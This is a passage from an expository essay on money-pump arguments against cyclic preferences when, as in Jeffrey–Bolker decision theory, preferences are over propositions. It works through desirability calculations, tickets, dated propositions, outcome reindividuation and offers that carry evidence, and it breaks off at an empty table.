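# Money pumps when preferences are over propositions

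## Ranking propositions, and the standard money pump

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent, following its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. Decision theorists argue that if a pattern of preferences exposes an agent to such a series, this counts against the pattern. The usual target is a cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The letters normally stand for goods, contracts or lotteries, which one person can hand to another for a fee.

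In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in which the agent ranks only propositions. A proposition is something true or false, and the theory models it as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. An agent that ranks one proposition above another judges that it would be better to learn that the first is true than that the second is. People can't hand propositions to each other, so it is not obvious what would count as a trade, a fee or a loss.

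*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) recommends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework over Leonard Savage's better-known one. In February 2025, a reader on the web forum LessWrong asked what inconsistent preferences would look like in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the familiar answer is a cycle of preferences, which leaves the agent open to a money pump. But there the agent ranks probability distributions, and the reader could not see how the idea carries over to propositions. The person who replied recommended work on combining the preferences of several people, where cycles do occur, and knew of nothing on cyclic preferences over propositions outside that field, though one could certainly weaken the axioms and still rank propositions.

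### One round of the pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a job offer in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A because it pays a lot more. She prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean knows her preferences and lets her exchange one contract for another whenever she pays him $20.

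| | Contract in hand | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A: full professor, $5,000 | $0 |
| After the first trade | C: assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| After the second trade | B: associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| After the third trade | A: full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

At each step she gets a contract she prefers to the one she gives up. After three steps she has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" ten years later. Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 paper was about exploitation. Its point may have been only that someone with such preferences would regret choosing any of the three.

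The candidate pays the first $20 only if she prefers C with $20 gone to A with nothing gone, and the later payments need similar preferences. To guarantee these preferences, Gustafsson assumes that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. He calls this version a souring of X. It is just like X except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about. This lets him simplify the example to a single loss. The agent trades A for C and C for B without charge, then trades B for A⁻, a souring of A that it still prefers to B. It ends with A⁻ when it could have kept A. Losing money is only one way to sour a prospect, and an agent that does not care about money shows no irrationality by losing it.

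A person can have cyclic preferences without being confused. Suppose someone cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in a cup of coffee and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when she tastes no difference. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Each preference has a sensible reason behind it, which is why an argument against the whole pattern is useful.

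By Gustafsson's definition, a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality must describe a possible situation in which people who violate the requirement but are otherwise rational "end up paying for something they could have kept for free", even though they understood the whole decision problem before their first choice. The situation only has to be possible, so there need be no actual dean. The agent must be otherwise rational so that the loss comes from the violation and not from another mistake. The exploiter must not know anything about the coming offers that the agent does not, because losing to a better-informed opponent need not be a sign of irrationality.

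Judged by that last condition, the three-trade pump fails. If the agent in the stripped-down version knows all three offers from the beginning, it can foresee that once it had B, it would pay for A⁻. Accepting the second trade therefore means ending with A⁻, while refusing means keeping C. The agent prefers C to A, and presumably also to a souring of A, so it will refuse. Accepting the first trade therefore means ending with C, while refusing means staying with A. The agent accepts the first trade and stops at C, so it never pays to get back what it started with. Gustafsson repairs the argument by rearranging the offers so that looking ahead no longer protects the agent. In the repaired versions, the first payment may be a reasonable choice given the agent's preferences. He objects to the structure of those preferences, which leaves the agent no better choice.

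### Desirability

Jeffrey's theory begins with a Boolean algebra of propositions, a collection closed under "not", "and" and "or". If "it rains" and "I take the bus" belong to it, so do "it does not rain" and "it rains or I take the bus". The agent has a probability P(A) for every proposition in the algebra, and a desirability V(A) for every proposition except the contradiction, which is true in no world.

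One formula ties the two together. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, gives it as an axiom. If X and Y are incompatible, so that no world makes both true, and "X or Y" has positive probability, then

V(X or Y) = [V(X)·P(X) + V(Y)·P(Y)] / P(X or Y).

The desirability of a loosely described proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by the probability of each way given the proposition. In Bradley's example, the desirability of a trip to the beach depends on how good the beach is in sun and in rain, and on how likely each is given the trip.

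In *Decision*, Jeffrey works through a small case under the motto "death before dishonor". Let A be "the agent is dead tomorrow" and B be "the agent is dishonoured today", where the agent would choose to die if dishonoured. Four kinds of world matter, one for each combination of truth values of A and B.

| A: dead tomorrow | B: dishonoured today | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.33 | 0 |
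| true | false | 0.33 | 1 |
| false | true | 0.01 | −100 |
| false | false | 0.33 | 10 |

A is true in the first two rows, which have a total probability of 0.66. Its desirability is (0.33 × 0 + 0.33 × 1) / 0.66 = 0.5. B is true in the first and third rows, which have a total probability of 0.34, and V(B) = (0.33 × 0 + 0.01 × (−100)) / 0.34, or about −2.9. So the agent prefers A to B, in line with the motto.

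The agent prefers A to B, but it also prefers the falsity of A to the falsity of B, since V(not-A) is about 6.8 and V(not-B) is 5.5. This is because learning that it will be alive tomorrow would give the best row of the table a probability of about 97 per cent, whereas learning that it has not been dishonoured would leave the second and fourth rows equally likely. Jeffrey uses the case to show that preferring A to B does not imply preferring the falsity of B to the falsity of A. So in a trade where losing something means that its proposition turns out false, an agent that prefers A to B will not necessarily find losing A worse than losing B.

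To tell whether a proposition is good or bad news, we compare its desirability with that of the tautology, the proposition true in every world. The tautology is the natural baseline because learning it gives no new information. Its desirability here is the average over all four rows, 2.63. A proposition's news value is its desirability minus the tautology's, so A has a news value of 0.5 − 2.63 = −2.13, and not-A has one of about +4.1.

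So far we have derived the ranking of propositions from P and V. Bolker's theorem instead starts with only a ranking and states conditions under which some P and V generate it. Two of these conditions are specific to this theory.

*Averaging.* For incompatible A and B, the agent never ranks "A or B" above both or below both. If it ranks A at least as high as B, then "A or B" falls somewhere from A down to B. Every ranking that comes from a V satisfies the axiom, and Jeffrey's proof takes one line. Put w = P(A given "A or B"). Then V(A or B) = w·V(A) + (1 − w)·V(B), and a weighted average of two numbers cannot lie outside them. The axiom also has some appeal of its own, since "A or B" leaves open which of the two is true. (There is an argument that an exploiter can profit from an agent that violates averaging, just as from one with a cycle.)

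The impartiality axiom lets a theorist infer probabilities from preferences. Suppose that X and Y both have desirability 0, and that Z, which is incompatible with both, has probability 0.2 and desirability 10. If X also has probability 0.2, "X or Z" has desirability 5. If Y has probability 0.6, "Y or Z" has desirability 2.5, because Z makes up a smaller share of its probability. So an agent that is indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z" must regard X and Y as equally probable. By the axiom, an agent that is indifferent with one such Z must also be indifferent when any other proposition incompatible with X and Y replaces Z.

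Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, frankly called the second axiom a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". The description is fair, because although Jeffrey's theory has no lotteries among its basic objects, impartiality plays much of the role that lotteries play in other theories.

Bolker proved that if the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies the two axioms and a continuity condition, and the algebra is atomless, then there are a probability P and a second measure U such that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when U(X)/P(X) ≥ U(Y)/P(Y). The ratio V = U/P is the desirability. "Atomless" means that every proposition other than the contradiction splits into more specific ones, so each row of Jeffrey's table must stand for a proposition that can be split further, not a single world.

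The ranking does not always determine unique probabilities and desirabilities. For suitable constants a, b, c and d, the pair P′ = cU + dP and U′ = aU + bP yields the same ranking as P and U. Hájek notes in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* that the probabilities are unique only if the desirabilities have no upper and no lower bound. If an agent has a best or a worst possible piece of news, infinitely many probability functions fit its ranking equally well. Before using such an agent's preferences to construct a bet or a fee, it is worth checking which features of the probabilities and desirabilities the ranking fixes.

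### Lotteries, functions and propositions

The acts of Jeffrey's agent are propositions too, so "I take the bus" belongs to the same algebra as "the traffic is heavy" and "I arrive late". Bradley describes acts as the propositions that the agent believes it can make true at will. The agent chooses by making one of them true.

One of Bradley's examples shows how far this is from the older theories. An agent with an appointment can walk and arrive a little late whatever happens, or take a bus, which will arrive early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. Walking has a value of −1. The bus has a value of −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic.

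| Theory | What the agent ranks | The bus, as an object of preference | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann and Morgenstern | lotteries over outcomes | a stated chance of arriving late and a stated chance of arriving early | part of the lottery's description |
| Savage | functions from states to consequences | late if the traffic is heavy, early if it is light | the agent's own, for states that do not depend on the act |
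| Jeffrey and Bolker | propositions | the set of worlds in which the agent takes the bus | the agent's own, given that it takes the bus |

If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, all three routes give the same answer: taking the bus has a value of −0.5, which is higher than the value of walking. Now suppose the agent regards taking the bus as a sign of heavy traffic, and assigns heavy traffic a probability of 0.9 conditional on taking the bus. Then V("I take the bus") = 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1 = −1.7, so walking has the higher desirability. Savage's theory doesn't allow this calculation, because it requires states that the act doesn't influence and gives each state the same probability for every act.

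The three domains also differ in size. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, for any two lotteries and any chance k, there is also a lottery, called a mixture, that gives the first with chance k and the second otherwise. (The independence axiom, which most critics of the theory attack, concerns these mixtures.) An exploiter can therefore put together almost any offer and be sure that the agent has a preference about it.

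Savage's theory is just as permissive. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu 2018) lists its ingredients: a set of states, a set of consequences, acts that are functions from states to consequences, and a preference relation over the acts. Every such function counts as an act, including the one on which the bus arrives early in heavy traffic and late in light traffic, which no passenger believes to be on offer. Bradley gives a more troubling example. How much someone likes getting £100 depends on inflation, so a careful description of the consequence would be "£100 when inflation is low". Savage then needs the agent to have a preference about an act that yields this consequence in states where inflation is high. The economist Robert Aumann raised a similar objection in a 1971 letter, and Savage replied that such acts need not be available and that they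 serve "something like construction lines in geometry". Bradley thinks this reply underrates the difficulty, and he seems right, since a construction line can exist alongside the rest of the figure but no state of the world can have both low and high inflation.

Herrmann and colleagues avoid such cases through a principle they call austerity, which holds that a decision theory should leave out events that the agent regards as impossible. Jeffrey's theory can satisfy this principle. Every act-proposition A comes with a probability distribution over the ways things might turn out, P( · given A), and Jeffrey describes the link to von Neumann and Morgenstern in those terms. But the agent has preferences only about distributions that fit its own beliefs. A gamble can therefore be used to pump the agent only if the agent's algebra contains the proposition that the agent accepts the gamble. The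 agent's own beliefs then determine what follows if that proposition is true.

### A cycle without a V

The name "Jeffrey's decision theory" is often used for three different things. The first is the framework, in which the agent ranks propositions in a Boolean algebra. The second is the set of axioms on the ranking, which include transitivity, averaging and impartiality. The third is a rule for choosing. Jeffrey's original rule, now known as evidential decision theory, is to make true whichever available proposition has the highest desirability.

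The choice rule is the most disputed of the three. Bradley imagines a diner deciding whether to eat at Chez Posh, a very expensive restaurant. People who eat there are mostly rich, so "I eat at Chez Posh" is excellent news, and evidential decision theory recommends going. This is terrible advice if the diner cannot afford it. Causal decision theorists conclude that one should choose an act for what it would bring about, not for what it indicates. One can agree with them and still rank propositions by V, as long as one does not use that ranking to choose between acts.

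Transitivity is one of the axioms, and a cycle violates it. Suppose an agent prefers proposition A to proposition B, B to proposition C, and C to A. If a single V represented these preferences, V(A) would be greater than V(B), V(B) greater than V(C), and V(C) greater than V(A). V(A) would then be greater than itself, which is impossible. An agent with cyclic preferences therefore has no V, so Jeffrey's theory cannot represent the LessWrong reader's agent, even as one with odd desirabilities.

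An agent in this framework can still have cyclic preferences, because nothing in the definition of a Boolean algebra stops it from ranking the algebra's members in a circle. Such an agent may even have coherent probabilities for A, B and C. But no calculation like the one for "death before dishonor" can show where it ranks "A or B", or how much it would give up to have A true instead of B. A money pump argument against it can therefore use only its preferences and whichever axioms one chooses to keep.

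Jeffrey's own account may not need a money pump to rule out cyclic preferences. He compares decision theory to logic and treats a set of preferences as consistent if some probabilities and utilities would make all of them true together. A cycle fails that test even if no one exploits it. Hájek counts transitivity among the axioms that are clearly demands of rationality, and regards completeness, continuity and atomlessness more as technical conditions that keep the numbers well behaved. He also points out that Jeffrey introduced the preference axioms only in chapter 9 of his book and spent little time defending them, since for Jeffrey probabilities and desirabilities came first. Jeffrey's position is coherent, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that all preferences should fit a single V, because she already accepts that a cycle has no V. A sure loss that she could foresee would give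 her a different kind of reason to avoid cycles.

The difficult part of the argument is getting from the ranking to the loss. This takes little work if preference is nothing more than a disposition to choose, as many economists have held. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers reject that view and take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices and is not identical with them. Jeffrey's theory needs something like the philosophers' view, because so much of what the agent ranks is beyond its control. In his example, a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she cannot affect the weather.

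She could also prefer sun to rain, rain to snow, and snow to sun. This cycle over propositions rules out a V, just as the candidate's cycle does. But sunny weather is not hers to give up, and no one can give her snow in exchange for it.

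## What it means to hold a proposition and exchange it

The dean's candidate began with a contract, gave it up and got it back. Contracts suit a money pump well because she can have only one at a time, she still wants the one she has, and she can give it up when a better one is offered. Each of these conditions is harder to meet with propositions, even when the agent controls whether they are true.

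### Propositions that overlap

In most applications of preference theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the things ranked are mutually exclusive. Economists do this by ranking whole bundles of goods, since a bundle of exactly two apples is never also a bundle of exactly three. The propositions in Jeffrey's algebra can't all be mutually exclusive, because along with A the algebra contains "A or B", which A entails.

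Abram Demski's *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, which builds a trading game for propositions, allows questions such as "Would you rather be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller?" Since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, an agent that swaps "I am a feminist bank teller" for "I am a bank teller" receives a proposition that was already true, and it is hard to say what the agent has lost. Perhaps it is now a bank teller and not a feminist, but then it received the narrower proposition "I am a bank teller and not a feminist", which may have a very different desirability. Or perhaps it gave up only a guarantee, so that it is still certain to be a bank teller but may or may not be a feminist. Demski uses "holding" in roughly this second way. The proposition held describes what is settled so far, and each choice replaces it with a new one.

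Overlap between propositions can also make the agent refuse a trade that seems favorable according to its ranking. Suppose an employee may get a promotion, a transfer, both or neither.

| Promotion | Transfer | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.3 | 10 |
| yes | no | 0.1 | 2 |
| no | yes | 0.3 | 4 |
| no | no | 0.3 | 0 |

Suppose an employee assigns probability 0.3 to having both a promotion and a transfer, 0.1 to having only the promotion, and 0.3 to having only the transfer, and values these outcomes at 10, 2 and 4. The promotion's desirability is (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.4 = 8, and the transfer's is (0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 4) / 0.6 = 7. She would rather learn that she has the promotion, because three times out of four it comes with the transfer. But if she has only the transfer, she would refuse to exchange it for only the promotion, since she would go from 4 to 2. An exploiter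 therefore can't use her preference between the two propositions to get her to make this trade.

The obvious remedy is to build the pump only from propositions that exclude one another, such as "promotion without transfer" and "transfer without promotion". The argument then applies to fewer agents, because an agent could have cyclic preferences over three compatible propositions but no cycle among the exclusive ones. Unless averaging or some other axiom connects the two sets of preferences, the exploiter has no cycle of trades to offer that agent.

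### Knowing that one has it

Suppose that A has a desirability of 10, not-A has a desirability of 0, and the agent gives A a probability of 0.5. The tautology then has a desirability of 5, so A has a news value of 5. When the agent learns A, only ways for A to be true remain possible, so the tautology's desirability rises to 10 and A's news value falls to 0.

The drop is gradual if the agent becomes confident of A by degrees. The tautology's desirability is P(A)·V(A) + P(not-A)·V(not-A). Subtracting this from V(A) gives

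news value of A = P(not-A) × (V(A) − V(not-A)).

| P(A) | Desirability of the tautology | News value of A | News value of not-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | −9 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | undefined |

V(A) is 10 in every row. Some presentations fix the tautology's desirability at zero instead. Desirability then equals news value, and A's desirability falls from 5 to 0. *Desire Expectation Invariance* argues that the standard formulation of the theory is inconsistent with the assumption that a proposition's desirability is independent of its probability and truth-value, and that a well-known argument by David Lewis about desire and belief depends on this assumption.

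The candidate valued her contract as much after she signed it as before, but an agent that is certain of A ranks A equal to the tautology. Similarly, someone who is sure that tomorrow will be sunny would pay nothing to make it so, however much she likes the sun. The agent's attachment to A shows instead in how it ranks not-A, which becomes worse news as A becomes more probable. An exploiter might try to use this, since people also pay to avoid losses.

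In the last row, the agent cannot even compare what it has with what the exploiter is offering. When A has probability 1, any proposition B that is incompatible with A has probability 0. In Bolker's representation, V(B) is the ratio U(B)/P(B), and here both numbers are zero, leaving no weights for averaging over the ways B could be true. The agent may remember that it used to rank B above A, but its present ranking does not include B.

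The problem arises because the theory treats propositions as sets of worlds. The actual world either belongs to such a set or doesn't, and this can't change over time. So the agent cannot acquire A by A's becoming true and then lose it by A's becoming false.

One could reply that agents are never quite certain, so B stays in the ranking. In *Decision*, Jeffrey holds that choosing an act raises its probability close to 1 but not to 1, because the agent may bungle the attempt or change its mind. But if an agent that has chosen A is 99 per cent sure of it, B would mostly come true through an accident or a change of mind. V(B) would then mostly measure how good it is to have B in those ways, whereas an exploiter who offers B in the ordinary way needs to know how much the agent values getting B that way.

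### Dates, tickets and end points

Jeffrey's examples, "dead tomorrow" and "dishonoured today", suggest a remedy because they include dates. Take the proposition "I own the vase when trading ends." At noon the agent can have the vase on her shelf while this proposition is still uncertain. Holding the vase at noon means that the proposition will be true if she makes no further trade. After she exchanges the vase for a clock, the proposition that will be true if she makes no further trade is "I own the clock when trading ends." If the rules allow each trader only one object, the two propositions cannot both be true, and neither is certain before trading ends.

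Adding dates to propositions works as long as the agent does not already know what she will do. If she is certain at noon that she will trade the vase away and not get it back, then "I own the vase when trading ends" has probability 0 even while she still owns it. Jeffrey thinks a decision-maker treats the probabilities of her own options as set by her deliberation, not as facts about the rest of nature. This lets her leave her later choices open while she considers the present one. But adding dates does not help with propositions outside her control, such as "It snows tomorrow".

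A theorist can invent a ticket for such propositions. Whoever holds the ticket for A can demand that the issuer make A true. The agent can own the ticket without being certain of A, and can hand it over before anyone redeems it. A bet on A, by contrast, pays out if A turns out to be true and doesn't change how likely A is. Demski's game includes both bets and direct trades for propositions. He remarks that after a trade for A, a test of A can only come out true, because the trade made A true.

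The agent's ranking of tickets need not match its ranking of the propositions on them, because owning the ticket for A is a proposition with its own desirability. Suppose the issuer honours the ticket with probability 0.8, and otherwise A is as likely as before. With the numbers used earlier, owning the ticket has a desirability of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. If the issuer is better at producing snow than sun, an agent that prefers sun may reasonably choose the snow ticket. An agent with cyclic preferences has no V from which to calculate the desirability of a ticket, so the exploiter must assume that the agent ranks the tickets in the same cycle as the weather propositions.

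Introducing an issuer can also change the agent's preferences. A money-pump argument needs only a possible situation, so it may include someone who controls the weather. But the agent has to believe that this person exists, and snow may be worth less, or be more alarming, in a world where someone sells it on demand than it is in ours.

The third approach uses no objects. Gustafsson uses decision trees whose branches end in final outcomes, each of which describes the world in a way that captures everything the agent cares about. At a given point in the tree, the agent holds A if refusing every later offer leads to A. Accepting a trade moves the agent to a part of the tree where refusing every later offer leads to a different outcome.

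| What the agent holds | What an exchange changes | What the pump has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| a dated proposition, true if trading stops now | which proposition about the close will be true | that trades settle these propositions, and that the agent leaves its later choices open |
| a ticket for a proposition | who can demand that the issuer make it true | that the agent trusts the issuer, and ranks tickets as it ranks the propositions |
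| the end point reached by refusing every later offer | which end points the agent can still reach | that two different branches can end in the same place |

End points are the best model for most purposes. They cover dated propositions as a special case, since the description at the end of a branch can include who finally owns the vase. If each description also includes the choices that led to it, the end points are mutually exclusive, because no world contains two different series of choices by the same agent at the same times. No end point is certain while the agent's choices remain open. Tickets are worth the added complexity only when the cycle concerns something like the weather. The end-point model needs defending on the last entry in the table.

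### Getting back to A

In Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*, the agent completes its cycle and returns to the object it started with. An agent can get a vase back this way, but it can't make it true again that it has never traded the vase.

Suppose an agent trades a vase for a clock, the clock for a lamp, and the lamp for the vase. Let A₀ be "I own the vase at the end and never traded it", and let A₃ be "I own the vase at the end after three trades." Let C and B be the propositions that she ends with the clock and with the lamp, respectively. If her trades express preferences among these end points, she prefers C to A₀, B to C, and A₃ to B. These preferences contain no cycle. Desirabilities of 0 for A₀, 1 for C, 2 for B and 3 for A₃ represent them, and she violates no axiom. She also doesn't lose, because she considers A₃ with a small fee deducted still far better than A₀.

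An agent can't move from one possible world to another, let alone around a circle of them, because a possible world in Jeffrey's sense includes everything that ever happens in it. Informal diagrams of preferences can hide this. In the forum post *a confusion about preference orderings*, for example, the arrows join letters that stand for "something like 'world states'", and the state of the world at a moment could in principle recur.

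Philosophers often defend transitivity by describing outcomes more finely in this way. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines and criticises the practice. In John Broome's example, Maurice chooses staying at home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would look cowardly. These choices form a cycle, but Maurice can say that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He ranks the first of these outcomes above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second.

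Broome objects that this defence would explain away every apparent cycle. If an agent may always distinguish outcomes by how it came to them, transitivity rules out nothing that anyone might choose. He sees two ways to prevent this. The first is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second is to allow any distinction, but require the agent to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in such a way.

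Both remedies imply that some single preferences are irrational. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) presents this as the difficulty for what he calls moderate Humeanism, the view that no single preference is irrational but some patterns of preferences are, including cycles. If a moderate Humean accepts a requirement of indifference, she gives up the claim that no single preference is irrational. If she rejects it, Broome argues, rationality no longer limits a person's practical preferences, so her objection to cycles doesn't constrain the choices people actually make. James Dreier has answered on her behalf that whether Maurice's pattern is rational depends on what he cares about. It is rational if he cares about the relation between staying at home and the option he turned down. It is not rational if he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care.

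Only one of Broome's two remedies suits a theory of propositions. Treating A₀ and A₃ as the same outcome would require removing the trades from the algebra. But Jeffrey's agent chooses by making propositions true, and "I accept this offer" is one of them. Without it, the algebra could not represent the agent as trading. So A₀ and A₃ must remain distinct propositions, and the agent can return to the start only by being indifferent between them.

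The defence from finer description is also weaker in Jeffrey's framework than in other theories, where redescribing the outcomes replaces the old list with a new one. Jeffrey's algebra still contains the coarse proposition A, "I own the vase at the close", alongside A₀ and A₃, and the agent ranks it too. Suppose she gives A₀ a probability of 0.3 and A₃ a probability of 0.1, and regards these as the only ways for A to be true. Then V(A) = (0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 3) / 0.4 = 0.75, which puts A below both the clock and the lamp, so she never preferred A to B. An observer who inferred a cycle from her trades misread the last one, which showed only that she prefers A₃ to B. But if she does rank A, B and C in a cycle, drawing finer distinctions will not remove it. Transitivity therefore still rules out some preferences, though her trades alone may not reveal whether she has them.

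### Choices and valuations

Sobel (1997), in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, draws a distinction between pairwise preferences and preferences *tout court* that explains this gap. Pairwise preferences are certain hypothetical choices, and he gives an example in which a rational agent's pairwise preferences cycle. Preferences *tout court* are relations between the agent's actual valuations, and Sobel argues that these cannot cycle. In Maurice's case, his choices from pairs cycle even though his valuations put the four finely described outcomes in a linear order.

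For the sake of his argument, Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, adopts the economists' view that a preference is a disposition to choose, though he adds that the definition needs fixing to allow for indifference. Preferences of this kind are what an exploiter needs, because they guarantee that the agent takes each trade. They are also the kind that Sobel thinks can reasonably cycle.

Sobel's *Money Pumps* (2001) asks what happens when George, an agent with reasonable cyclic preferences, meets an exploiter. George reasons backwards from the last offer, which saves him from one pump but ruins him in another, designed by Rabinowicz. Sobel thinks that George could protect himself if he could commit to a whole course of action, but that lacking this ability is a misfortune, not a fault. If Sobel is right, a pump can take money from someone whose valuations are in perfect order, so George's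 losses would not be evidence against cyclic valuations, which are what Jeffrey's axioms rule out. A pump meant to support those axioms has to begin with an agent whose ranking of propositions is itself circular.

Sobel's own theory assesses acts by the entire worlds in which they result. *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* gives a reason for preferring this to a theory that counts only the consequences of an act. Suppose that Frank cares about speaking the truth for its own sake. Whether he speaks the truth is not a causal consequence of anything he says, so such a theory would ignore something he cares about. The same goes for an owner who promised her grandmother never to part with the vase. She ends up with the same vase either way but still has an excellent reason to prefer A₀ to A₃, so agents cannot be required, as a general rule, to ignore history.

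### What closes the cycle

A₃⁻ is the proposition "I own the vase at the end, after three trades, and have paid a fee." The exploiter needs the agent to prefer A₃⁻ to B, B to C, and C to A₀. These preferences form a cycle only if she also prefers A₀ to A₃⁻, that is, if she would rather have kept the vase all along than have it back minus the fee. The result is a loss by her own standards only if she has this further preference.

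The agent prefers A₀ to A₃⁻ if she is indifferent between A₀ and A₃ and regards losing the fee as a change for the worse. Broome can say that rationality requires this indifference wherever the history gives her no good reason to care about it. A moderate Humean can instead ask the agent whether she is indifferent, but then the argument applies only to agents who say yes. That conclusion is weaker but still respectable, and most vase owners would say yes. The agent could also face the choice between A₀ and A₃⁻ in practice. If she knows the whole series of offers, she can refuse them all and end with A₀, or accept them all and end with A₃⁻. Maurice's case is different because no single choice could offer him both of his ways of staying at home.

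An agent could still insist that she enjoyed the trading and paid the fee for entertainment. We could ask whether she would pay the same fee to swap a coin three times for identical coins. If she would not, the enjoyment is probably an excuse. She can reply that swapping coins is not like swapping vases, and she can keep drawing such distinctions as long as we keep asking. At some point, we have to either say, as Broome does, that a difference is too trivial to justify a preference, or accept her explanation.

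The agent's preferences must also stay the same throughout the trades. Jeffrey expects something similar, which he calls rigidity, in any genuine decision problem. As the agent deliberates, the probability of an act may change, but the probabilities of other things given that act stay fixed. This keeps the act's desirability constant, because V(A) depends only on how probable the various outcomes are given A. An agent with cyclic preferences has no V to keep constant, but the dealer still needs her to rank the vase, the clock and the lamp the same way at the third offer as at the first. Her ranking may change if the dealer seems unusually eager to get the vase, because she may then reconsider what it is worth.

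## What an offer and its acceptance tell the agent

A dealer's offer can change what an owner thinks of her vase and of the object he would give her in exchange. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, give the example of someone with very low self-esteem who is confident that a prestigious law firm won't offer her a job. She would take an offer as a sign that the job was less grand than she had supposed. So she can think that, if the firm were to want her, accepting the job as she now imagines it would be good, and still plan to decline if the firm does make an offer.

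An agent can consistently prefer B to A and still decline to trade A for B. When a dealer offers the trade, the agent chooses between two more specific propositions: "the dealer offers B, I accept, and I end with B" and "the dealer offers B, I decline, and I keep A". The desirability of A or B is an average over all the ways it could be true, and most of those ways may not involve a dealer.

### Desirability given an offer

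Huttegger and Rothfus use Bradley's definition of conditional desirability:

V(X given Y) = V(X and Y) − V(Y).

The conditional desirability of X given Y is how good or bad the news of X would be for an agent that had already learned Y. Learning "X and Y" is the same as learning Y and then X, so the news value of "X and Y" is the news value of Y plus whatever X adds once the agent knows Y. If Y guarantees X, then X adds nothing, so its conditional desirability is 0.

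Suppose an agent has A, which is worth 6. B is worth 10 if it is genuine and 0 if it is fake, and the agent thinks it 80 per cent likely to be genuine. B therefore has a desirability of 8, and the agent prefers it to A. Now a dealer who can tell whether B is genuine offers it in exchange for A. The agent believes the dealer would offer a genuine B with probability 0.1 and a fake one with probability 0.6. The probability that B is genuine and the dealer offers it is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that B is fake and the dealer offers it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Given the offer, B is genuine with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 0.4. Accepting therefore has a desirability of 4 and declining 6, so the agent declines.

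Let O be the proposition that the dealer makes the offer. V(O) is an average of 4 (for accepting) and 6 (for declining), weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is to do each. If it thinks the two equally likely, V(O) is 5, so accepting has a conditional desirability of −1 and declining has one of +1. If it is nearly sure that it will decline, V(O) is close to 6, and the conditional desirabilities are close to −2 and 0. Declining is 2 higher in both cases because the formula subtracts the same V(O) from each option. The agent therefore doesn't need to predict its choice before making it.

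The agent would trade with a less selective dealer. If the dealer were only twice as likely to offer B when it is fake as when it is genuine, his offer would lower the probability that B is genuine from 0.8 to about 0.67. Accepting would then have a desirability of about 6.7, still more than 6.

Sometimes an agent should refuse an offer that changes none of its probabilities. Bradley and Leitgeb's *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* begins with a bookie who offers a bet on heads only if a coin has already landed tails, so the offer reveals the result. In the next case, Forgery, the bookie offers the bet however the coin lands, but if the coin lands heads, someone has secretly replaced everyone's banknotes with excellent forgeries. The agent learns nothing about the coin from this offer, so it should still think heads and tails equally likely. But if it accepts an even bet of £10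 on heads, it will either win worthless paper or lose real money, so the bet has an expected value of −£5.

Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that an agent should not always bet at the odds that match its beliefs. Jeffrey's agent needs no special rule for Forgery. It evaluates "I accept the bet", and it does not win £10 of real money in any world where that is true. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) gives a more everyday case, in which a bookie will reveal whether you are buying or selling the bet only after you have agreed to it. His offer need not change your view of the proposition, but you would be wise to suspect that he knows more than you do and will choose the side that suits him.

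### Three good trades in a circle

In the refusal example, the dealer's offer stopped a trade that the agent's ranking seemed to favour. Offers can also lead an agent without cyclic preferences through a full cycle of trades.

Let A, B and C each be worth 10 if good and 0 if bad. The agent has A and thinks each object is equally likely to be good or bad, so all three have a desirability of 5. A dealer has already inspected them, and the agent thinks he is more likely to offer a good object than a bad one. He makes three surprise offers. His offer of B raises the probability that B is good to 0.6, his offer of C raises C's to 0.7, and his offer of A raises A's to 0.8. News about one object doesn't change the probabilities for the others. For now, each fee lowers desirability by 0.5, and paying it gives the agent no evidence.

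| Offer | Desirability of declining | Desirability of accepting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
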